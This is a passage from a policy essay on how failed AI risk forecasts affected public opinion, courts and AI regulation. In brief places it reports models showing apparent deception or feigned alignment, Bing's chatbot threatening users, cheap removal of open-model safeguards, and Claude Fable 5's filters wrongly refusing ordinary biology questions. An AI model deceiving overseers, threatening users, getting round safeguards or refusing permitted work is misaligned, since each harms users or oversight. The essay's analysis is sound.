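Officials and politicians reacted differently from the public. Before 1976 American health authorities had mostly waited for a new virus and then planned their response. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, they began planning ahead after the swine flu scare. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006), who had helped to run the campaign, recall that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in 1976 that influenza pandemics came every 11 years. In 2005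 the *New York Times* observed that there had been none for 37 years and that one might therefore be due. Two senators, Barack Obama and Richard Lugar, were also calling for preparations. The failures of the 1976 forecast and the 11-year pattern had not discredited the subject.

People have kept believing other warnings for decades, although the worst case has not happened. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the middle of the twentieth century, and many people still take the danger seriously. Public concern about climate change has also survived failed predictions of mass starvation and hundreds of millions of deaths. In both cases people had other evidence of the danger. Governments kept their nuclear weapons, and thermometers showed that the world was warming, so people still had reason to worry when a predicted date passed.

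These examples are also the ones people remember. Nobody has kept a list of the movements that lost their audience after a failed prediction and disappeared, so the survival of two famous ones doesn't show how common survival is. The two examples do show that people sometimes keep listening after a few false alarms, unlike the villagers in Aesop's fable.

### Opinion about AI

If failed forecasts had made Americans dismiss warnings about AI, their concern should have fallen, but it has barely changed since 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many of the best-known warnings also appeared. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although the 2024 elections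 passed without a decisive deepfake.

These polls are evidence against a large cry-wolf effect among the public, but they cannot isolate the effect of failed forecasts, because in the same years models improved quickly, far more people used them, and people began to worry about their jobs. Concern could have been higher if the early forecasts had come true, or if nobody had made them. Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI may also be thinking of schoolwork or unemployment and have no opinion about biological weapons.

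Most people may also not know that any forecast failed. The laboratory trial with novices came out in February 2026, after the last of these polls, and few voters follow that field. Residents of the American Southeast greatly underestimated how many tornado warnings were false, even though the warnings were about their own homes. The public probably doesn't track forecasts about AI any more accurately. The people who do track them argue about AI policy professionally, and national polls include hardly any of them.

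No published experiment appears to have tested whether a failed forecast about AI weakens the response to the next one. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by telling a random half of their participants about a 2023 forecast and the later evidence against it, then showing everyone the same new warning about a stronger model and asking whether they support a precaution. If 60% of the uninformed half supported it, about 1,500 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. By varying the old forecast, the researchers could also learn whether people more readily forgive a forecaster who gave a 5% chance than one who sounded certain, and whether they hold one person's mistake against a different speaker.

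## How did governments, courts and commentators react when the forecasts looked weak?

The people who write AI laws, veto them or fight them in court are more likely than voters to know that a forecast failed. If a failed forecast changed one of their decisions, the decision should have come after the evidence against the forecast, and they would probably have mentioned that evidence. If they promised the decision before that evidence appeared, or gave other reasons for it, it probably had another cause.

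### The veto of SB 1047

Michigan Public (2024) reported that California's legislators passed SB 1047 overwhelmingly. The bill would have made companies liable for harm their AI models caused, and required them to be able to switch off a model that someone misused or that went out of control.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their cost and the computing power needed to train them. He thought this could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used its system for anything risky. He refused to accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and wrote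 that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Newsom asked for evidence he thought was missing. He did not cite the OpenAI and RAND studies from eight months earlier, or any forecast that had failed. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He still took other warnings about AI seriously. Twelve days before the veto, he had signed two laws against election deepfakes, seven weeks before the vote that would test the warnings about them. In his veto message, he counted deepfakes among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that deserved regulation, but he wanted more evidence about catastrophes.

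Industry lobbying is a serious rival explanation for Newsom's veto. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are Californian. Michigan Public linked the veto to the burden on those companies during a global race, though the message does not mention China. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Politicians choose which reasons to publish, so the message alone cannot show how much the lobbying mattered. The bill Newsom signed a year later is better evidence.

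### Washington and Paris

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI along with dozens of other Biden orders. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the AI order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The party made that promise four months before the election, in which no deepfake proved decisive. The change of government is enough to explain the revocation. If Kamala Harris had won, officials would have had the same evidence about biology and elections, and the order would very likely have survived.

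The new administration did not dismiss the biological warning either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and called for tests of frontier models for national security risks. The Biden order had also provided for DNA screening.

In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from the name. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He based his argument on economic growth and American leadership, and suspected large companies of wanting safety rules to protect them from competitors. Three weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released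 a model that rivalled American ones, which made competition with China hard to ignore.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the declaration did not address national security enough and was too vague about how countries would govern AI. Neither position depended on a failed forecast. The lack of any recent AI disaster probably made Vance's speech easier to give, but he did not base his argument on it.

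### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued from a failed prediction. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

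Sacks was arguing against the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He observed that the leading models scored about the same on tests, and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, instead of one becoming best at everything. He did not mention biological weapons or election deepfakes. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* likewise describes his point as being that one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

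The close race is some evidence against the idea that a small lead quickly grows into an unbeatable one. But nobody had expected a take-off by August 2025, so the close race could not rule out a later one. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, placed the most dramatic acceleration in 2027. Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with Sacks and thought GPT-5 counted against both the destructive and the utopian extremes, though a single release can't settle much about either.

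The facts Sacks cited are also less reassuring about other dangers. If several companies have similar models, no one of them can easily dominate, as Sacks argued. But an attacker then has several models to try, including the open ones Sacks welcomed, which he said offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. As the Llama 2 experiment showed, people can strip the safeguards from an open model cheaply. So the competition that weakens the warning about take-off may also give more reason to worry about misuse.

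His post cannot have caused the administration's change of direction, which came seven months earlier, but it gave the existing policy a new justification.

### Deepfake laws in court

One of the two California laws that Newsom signed on 17 September 2024, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who had spread it. The other, AB 2655, required online platforms with more than a million Californian users to remove such content when people reported it. Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire as "Mr Reagan", sued that day, minutes after the signing according to his lawyers' page, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He had posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire".

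Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked California's AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, a month before the election. In August 2025 he permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and the other plaintiffs, noting that the relevant facts and legal issues had not changed. The uneventful election therefore seems to have made no difference to his ruling.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) shows that the judge did not think the evidence of harm was thin. He accepted that political deepfakes had spread online and could influence voters, and gave the fake Biden robocall as an example. This was, if anything, generous to the state, since nobody knows whether the call kept anyone from voting.

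AB 2839 failed under American free-speech law, which requires a government that restricts political speech because of its content to show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest but found that it had less restrictive options. It already had laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, and it could have limited the new law to lies about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he treated as discrimination between viewpoints. Satirists could avoid punishment only by adding a label so large that on many videos it would fill the screen and, he wrote, "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether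 it covered the Harris video.

Evidence did matter on whether alternatives to censorship would work. An expert for Kohls described Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts, as a working alternative. Mendez wrote that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail, so the missing evidence was about remedies rather than harm.

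He also objected that AB 2839 punished content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, which he called "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete". Better proof that deepfakes sway voters would not have removed that objection. American courts are reluctant to let a government restrict speech based on a prediction, even a well-supported one. They would not normally apply the same test to a law requiring a company to report laboratory accidents.

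In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the court blocked the law because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The ruling did not depend on evidence. California appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026.

In that appeal, two free-speech groups, FIRE and TechFreedom, used the weak forecast against the law. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) argues that California acted "without any evidence of an existing problem". It cites Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on 78 election deepfakes and compares the fear of AI with earlier fears of the printing press, the telegraph, radio and television. "Without any evidence" is too strong, because the robocall came eight months before Newsom signed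 the law. The judges will need to weigh this argument only if they go beyond Section 230 to the question of free speech.

### The expert with the invented citations

In 2023, Minnesota had made it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls sued there too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law. To defend the law, Minnesota submitted statements on the dangers of deepfakes from two professors, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford.

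Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft his statement. The model cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, and he did not check the references. He admitted the errors and asked to correct them. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that this was an honest mistake but wrote that it "shatters his credibility with this Court". She excluded his statement and would not admit a corrected one, but she admitted West's statement.

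On the same day, 10 January 2025, Judge Provinzino still denied the request for a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the expert opinions as "largely irrelevant" to her decision. She found that Kohls had no right to sue because he had labelled his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would take them for real and the law did not cover them. Franson could sue because she had shared the Harris video without the label, but her delay of more than sixteen months weakened any claim that the matter was urgent.

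The appeals court agreed in February 2026. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that the court did not need to decide whether the law was constitutional. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* that the social network X also failed to get an early ruling in its own challenge, because it had not shown that the law could harm it.

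The judge accepted California's evidence, but the state still lost. Minnesota has kept its law so far, even though the judge in its case threw out half of its expert evidence. Neither outcome depended on how much harm deepfakes had done in 2024.

Evidence could still matter if the Minnesota case reaches the constitutional question. West discusses in a statement why answering a false video with true information may not work, and Provinzino called that a relevant fact. Mendez had found that this kind of evidence was missing in California. Experiments on whether corrections undo the effect of a fake would help Minnesota more than another count of deepfakes.

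### The laws of 2025

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Days earlier, Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

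By then the first uplift studies had found no significant effect, the 2024 elections were over and Sacks had declared the pessimists wrong. These laws were still easier to pass than SB 1047, at least in California, which suggests that weak forecasts had not discredited the case for regulating frontier models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, also helps to explain his veto of SB 1047. It applies to models above a certain amount of training computation, the kind of threshold he had criticised most in SB 1047, but it drops the earlier bill's requirement that companies be able to switch models off and its new liability for harm. The burden on companies is therefore a likelier reason for the veto than the threshold. Newsom had also asked for expert advice after the veto, and the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave him the kind of analysis he had said was missing.

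After the veto, Senator Wiener said in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary promises were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### A complaint from biology

By 2026 some people were complaining about precautions that companies had already taken. In June the blogger Cremieux published *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist. The biologist wrote that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would block questions about a person's own health or an undergraduate course, and that a history of interest in biology might be enough to make the model refuse everything.

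The post also reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 down after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The biologist partly blamed Amodei, who had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for government power to block dangerous models. If the biologist is right, an administration that opposed most AI regulation reacted to Amodei's warning more strongly than he intended.

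The biologist's main argument was that every technology has harmful uses, so whoever wants to restrict one should have to prove that it is unusually dangerous. The biologist did not argue that a forecast had failed. The biologist also called Amodei's examples of successful regulation, such as aircraft and medicines, misleading, because people remember the rules that lasted and fewer remember that the United States once controlled cryptography as a munition. That is a fair point about how people choose examples. The biologist's own example, airline deregulation in 1978, is weaker because the government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept certifying that aircraft were safe.

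In the post, the biologist also attacks Anthropic's competence. Outsiders cannot inspect its biosecurity tests, so the biologist examined a public test of its models' skill at analysing biological data. One question asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The answer given for another named the wrong sample as contaminated. These problems are real reasons to want outside scrutiny, like the objection to secret evidence in 2023. But they are weak evidence about the trials in which doctorate-level biologists tried to write laboratory protocols, and the biologist admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

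The post is one person's complaint, and it carried advertising for Mechanize, a company that sells training material to AI developers. But Anthropic loosened the filters in August, which supports the claim that the first version blocked too much harmless work, even if the warning behind it was justified.

### Calls to slow down, and the replies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, so someone who doubted that a slowdown was needed at that point could have signed.

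The argument intensified in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower progress, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

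Trump replied in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He later called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax, but added that people had to be "a little careful". Axios reported that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies seek in order to hurt competitors. These arguments are about motives and China, so even perfect forecasts would not have answered them.

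Other critics did argue from past false alarms. *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, a September column by Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, begins with the Mayan calendar and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Hyden thought companies should regulate themselves. In October the British campaign group Pull the Plug published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), in which a freelance writer listed failed predictions from the technology industry. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Some of these critics' examples were not failed warnings.

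| Example | Who cites it | What people had actually predicted | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world ends in December 2012 | R Street Institute | Modern writers read this into the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar; the Maya did not predict it | Yes, but it never had any evidence behind it |
| Apocalypse by 2023 | R Street Institute | Thunberg shared a 2018 report that humanity would die out unless it stopped using fossil fuels within five years | It was a deadline for action, not a date for the harm |
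| No more spam by 2006 | Jones | Bill Gates promised this in 2004 | Yes, but it was a promise, not a warning |
| People on Mars by about 2021 | Jones | Elon Musk predicted this in about 2011 | Yes, but it was also a promise |
| AI takes people's jobs | Jones | Many speakers, often without a date | Too vague to score as a group |
| AI may cause human extinction | Jones | Industry leaders said in 2023 that the risk deserved priority | No; they gave no date or probability |
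| An age of famine | CSIS | *The New Republic* announced it in 1964 | Mostly, partly because of better crops |
| A pandemic kills tens of millions in a short time | CSIS | A commentator said so in 2019 | Only in degree; the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |

None of these is a specific, dated warning about AI that later proved false. Critics had better examples available, including news reports that AI could be used to make biological weapons within two years and the expectation that deepfakes would decide elections.

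Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people have always been convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. That history, like Mueller's list of failed prophecies, still counts against a new warning. But the essay accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, and a failed prophecy based on the Mayan calendar is not evidence about what an AI model can do.

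Hyden also cites Anthropic's report that foreign adversaries had tried to use its technology to build weapons, as evidence that companies already take safety seriously. The report is equally evidence that the danger is real.

*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), published in the British online magazine UnHerd, depends much less on past forecasts than its headline suggests. Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, and points out that both Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had said something similar. He argues that AI is a tool with many uses, each needing its own rules. The Biden robocall supports his view, because the FCC fined its organiser under an older law, but the fine came eight months after the call. Punishing people afterwards works much less well for irreparable harm, which is why Newsom had refused to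 wait for a catastrophe even while vetoing a bill.

Jones called the threat of AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "very real" and did not want less regulation. He complained that the industry's exaggeration made people doubt the threat, though opinion polls do not yet show this. He suspected that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products' power or to attract investors before selling shares, and Anthropic did go public six weeks after his article. These possible motives are a reason to ask for evidence from people outside the company. They explain Coxon's warning less well, because Coxon had just left the company and warning of a 10% chance of killing everyone seems unlikely to attract investors.

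The dispute will be hard to settle by waiting, because Coxon said only that things "could" be out of control by the end of 2027, and Hubinger gave a probability.

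## How can the case for regulation survive a failed forecast?

Soice and her co-authors concluded in 2023 that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible. They gave no date or probability, so they left as much room for dispute as Coxon did. After the laboratory trial with beginners, a critic could call the claim false, and a supporter could answer that it was about later models.

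### Naming the model, the date and the probability

Suppose they had written this instead, with invented percentages:

> By the end of 2025, the best public models, with their safeguards removed, will at least double the share of beginners who can finish the main laboratory steps for making a virus within eight weeks, compared with beginners who have only the internet. We think this is 60% likely, and 85% likely for the models of 2028.

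Nine people finished all three core tasks in the trial, four with AI and five without. The groups were almost the same size, so if AI had doubled a beginner's chance of success, each person who finished would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group. The probability that exactly four of the nine would come from it is then about 10%. If AI made no difference, the probability is about 25%. If those are the only two possibilities, the forecast for 2025 falls from 60% to

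(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 38%.

The failed forecast weakens the case for regulation, and anyone can see by how much. The forecast for 2028 should fall by less, because later models may give better advice. The researchers' proposal that outsiders test large new models before release would have survived easily, because tests are cheap. Their proposal that developers remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data would have been harder to defend, because it might make models worse at ordinary biology.

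The essayist who searched for failed predictions of AI catastrophe also wants advocates to emphasise their uncertainty. One reader objected that urgent political action is very hard to get if advocates hedge every message, and that overconfidence damages a speaker's credibility only with technical people. Another thought many people would accept the risk of building superintelligent AI if they heard there was "only a 10%" chance of extinction.

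The objection about credibility is weak, because the people who decide on laws do check the evidence. Newsom asked for empirical evidence, and free-speech groups cited the study of 78 deepfakes against California. But hedged forecasts probably do get less attention. In the road-salting experiments, stating a chance of around 20% made students less likely to act, and forecasts of disaster that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online.

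An advocate can partly avoid that problem by being firm that the rule is needed, rather than that the harm will occur. For example, they can say confidently that "a 2% chance of an epidemic is reason enough to require this test," though this is still harder to campaign on than a flat prediction of an epidemic.

### Rules that wait for a capability

The essayist also suggested spending less effort on forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive. An if-then commitment does not need a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a developer must delay a model if it has the stated capability before the promised precautions are ready. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both agree to this, because the second person expects the commitment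 to require little more than testing.

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

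By September 2024 three companies had published detailed frameworks along these lines. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and promised not to release a model that still rated above "medium" after precautions. Anthropic set stronger protections for higher levels of capability and promised to pause if the protections were not ready. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible precautions, but matched them case by case. Sixteen companies had said they would have frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

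When Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not rule out the dangerous capability. The later null result with beginners therefore did not refute this statement, though the safeguards may have come early.

The strongest objection is that somebody has to choose the trigger and decide whether a model has reached it, which the laboratory trial shows can be hard. About 5% of the beginners with AI finished, which is below Karnofsky's 10%, but so few people took part that the true rate could have been above 10%. If the true rate was 5%, researchers would need about 180 people with AI, rather than 77, for an 80% chance of showing that it was below 10%. Even a trial that large would have measured success at separate, harmless tasks in a free laboratory, which is much easier than making and releasing a weapon, although the beginners had eight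 weeks instead of six months.

Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, so that precautions start when tests suggest the capability is near. A wide buffer burdens people who are doing nothing wrong, as the first filters on Claude Fable 5 did.

Companies can also move a trigger or drop the promise. Karnofsky describes an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. In 2024 he hoped this situation was not imminent, because a few companies interested in such commitments would probably build the best models. A closer race makes the clause easier to invoke. He expects voluntary promises alone to be too weak, and wants outside auditors and eventually regulation. If a legislature wrote the trigger, a company could not quietly change it, although it could lobby lawmakers to do so.

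*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a different failure, in which people never write the triggers down. In 2020, someone might have said that developers should pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and developers have not paused. The essay proposes that companies act as if they had promised to. But people who choose a trigger today already know which ones models have reached. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" could also cover a minor incident in a laboratory test, and few companies would have promised to stop all development over that.

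If-then commitments suit biological weapons better than election deepfakes. Karnofsky designed them for harms that people can prevent at a particular point, and thinks other methods may be better for harms that build up through many small incidents. No single model made political deepfakes dangerous, so it is hard to say what would have triggered a commitment.

### Rules that produce evidence

A government can also justify a rule by the information the rule will produce. If developers must test their models and report serious incidents, the results are useful whether they are alarming or reassuring. The laboratory trial was useful in this way because it led forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk.

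People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy have disagreed about whether this reasoning supports new laws now or later. In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, warned in an article available from Stanford RegLab that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted highly committal policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out which policies should follow if certain conditions were met, such as an AI system having a particular capability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments.

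Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from collecting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI, and some harms are harder to measure than others. If legislators wait for the published evidence to become convincing, they will tend to neglect problems that companies have kept private or that nobody has found a way to study.

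They also compare these calls with earlier campaigns for delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, especially since five of the seventeen researchers had business interests in AI that the 2024 article did not list. But people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right. Better tests of embedded chips before 1999 would have saved a lot of money on Y2K.

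The dispute had narrowed by July 2025, when the same seventeen researchers and three others published a second article, this time listing their business interests. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to prevent action, and wrote that policy should help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its models in good faith.

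Casper and colleagues also include most of this in the 15 measures they propose. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed laws requiring safety plans and incident reports.

The main remaining disagreements are about how much to require and of whom. Casper and his co-authors would apply reporting duties to models above a certain cost or amount of computation, because a mistake would mean only some unnecessary paperwork. The 2025 article warns against relying entirely on cost and computation, which are poor guides to danger. Casper's group has the better argument for requiring developers to register a model, because registration is cheap. An independent assessment costs more, so it matters more whether the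 threshold picks out the right models.

Critics of these rules can also object that a company forced to publish tests may choose ones it expects to pass, and that lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers because the records could be used against them in court. Casper and his co-authors want outside assessors, and they want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', so that a careless report becomes a legal risk. The comparison might work for companies of similar size with similar products, but it would do little if the whole industry ran the same inadequate tests.

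Another objection is that companies' reports will give governments reasons for stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors accept that this could happen but regard it as a consequence of people learning something important. That is a good answer if the reports reveal a danger, but it is less reassuring if a ministry interprets an ambiguous test result to support a rule it already wanted.

### Trials twice a year

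In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who worked with Active Site on the laboratory trial, notes that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and that a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He therefore proposes separate trials about every six months, each covering several models. Companies would still run quick tests on every release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

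The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million for leading written tests of biological knowledge. Staff were harder to find than money because the trial took four people's full attention for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap, and companies or government institutes could share the cost.

The first trial also established how well beginners do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of an informative later result. That is about the smallest gain that a repeat of the same size could reliably detect. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the first trial, to detect only a doubling as reliably. Repeated null results from small trials could therefore mislead people as easily as one.

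A six-month wait is acceptable only if a company can correct its mistake. It can tighten filters on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. Righetti accepts that the proposal fails in such cases, and where even a few months of extra risk would be too much. Trials with expert teams, who might design new weapons, will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

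He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial finds that they need them. Filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for the result would have to delay its model or release it without filters. A company that starts early can also use customers' complaints to make the filters block fewer harmless questions.

One objection is that this makes the case depend on a forecast again, because a company must spend money before anyone has shown a danger. Righetti partly answers it by separating the decision to develop a safeguard from the decision that it must work reliably, and by asking companies to think beforehand about which results would require it. If the danger never appears, the company has wasted some engineering work and frustrated some biologists, a much smaller loss than withdrawing a model.

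### A few measures that suit many futures

Jack Clark was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his newsletter, he looked back at OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses. He wrote that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

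Clark thinks OpenAI had asked what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself would do, although few such organisations exist. Misuse spread when the tools became easy to use. Apart from a study of fake news articles, OpenAI had also run too few experiments to support its list of predicted misuses. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged outsiders to build copies to prove the company wrong. By his rough estimate, the cost of training such a model fell about 200-fold in five years, so no government could have kept such models scarce for long.

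He concluded that people can often foresee what a technology will do but not when, on what scale or how badly. In policy, he wrote, "a little goes a long way". He preferred a couple of ideas that are good in every future to a confident bet on one future. He still backed OpenAI's 2019 suggestion that governments measure what AI can do and monitor its effects. In 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences to develop AI, a worldwide pause and new agencies to enforce compliance.

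Screening DNA orders is a good candidate for such a measure, because the case for it does not depend on AI and would still hold after a null result about chatbots. Clark describes in *Import AI 377* how MIT researchers placed 25 lightly disguised orders with DNA suppliers in 2023 for pieces of a pandemic influenza virus and a toxin. Twenty-four of the orders succeeded.

| Measure | If AI never makes weapons much easier | If it suddenly does |
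|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Costs money, and gives companies evidence in their favour | Gives early notice, if the tests measure the right ability |
| Screening DNA orders | Still hinders attackers who do not use AI | Hinders attackers who use AI too |
| A licence to train large models | Slows useful work and creates an agency with a reason to keep itself going | May stop a dangerous model before anyone has it |

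The last row contains the strongest objection to Clark's advice. The measures that are good in every future may be far too weak in the worst one, and a government that waits to see which future it is in may act too late. Clark acknowledged that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. By November 2026 Amodei, the head of Clark's company, was asking for the government to have the power to block risky training, which goes well beyond measuring and monitoring.

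Clark's main reason for caution was that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments do not give back powers once they have them. This is often true, but he overstated it when he guaranteed that nobody could reverse such powers. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in a day, and the United States stopped controlling airline fares in 1978. Advocates can also write an end date into a law, so that a legislature must review the evidence, including any failed forecast that had supported the law, before renewing it.

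### Giving the real reason

All these methods assume that the stated reason for a rule is the advocate's real one. An advocate who fears losing control of far more capable systems, but talks to legislators mainly about biological weapons, will want the law as much as before if a biological forecast fails. Listeners may then reasonably suspect that no evidence about biology would ever have mattered. Advocates can check for this by asking whether they would still support the law if they learned that AI gave no help with biological weapons. If they would, biology is not their main reason.

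Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for many years. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people, especially those who work in AI policy, to state their beliefs "loudly and often". He thinks listeners take the danger less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of believing in it. MIRI (2024) had already announced that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

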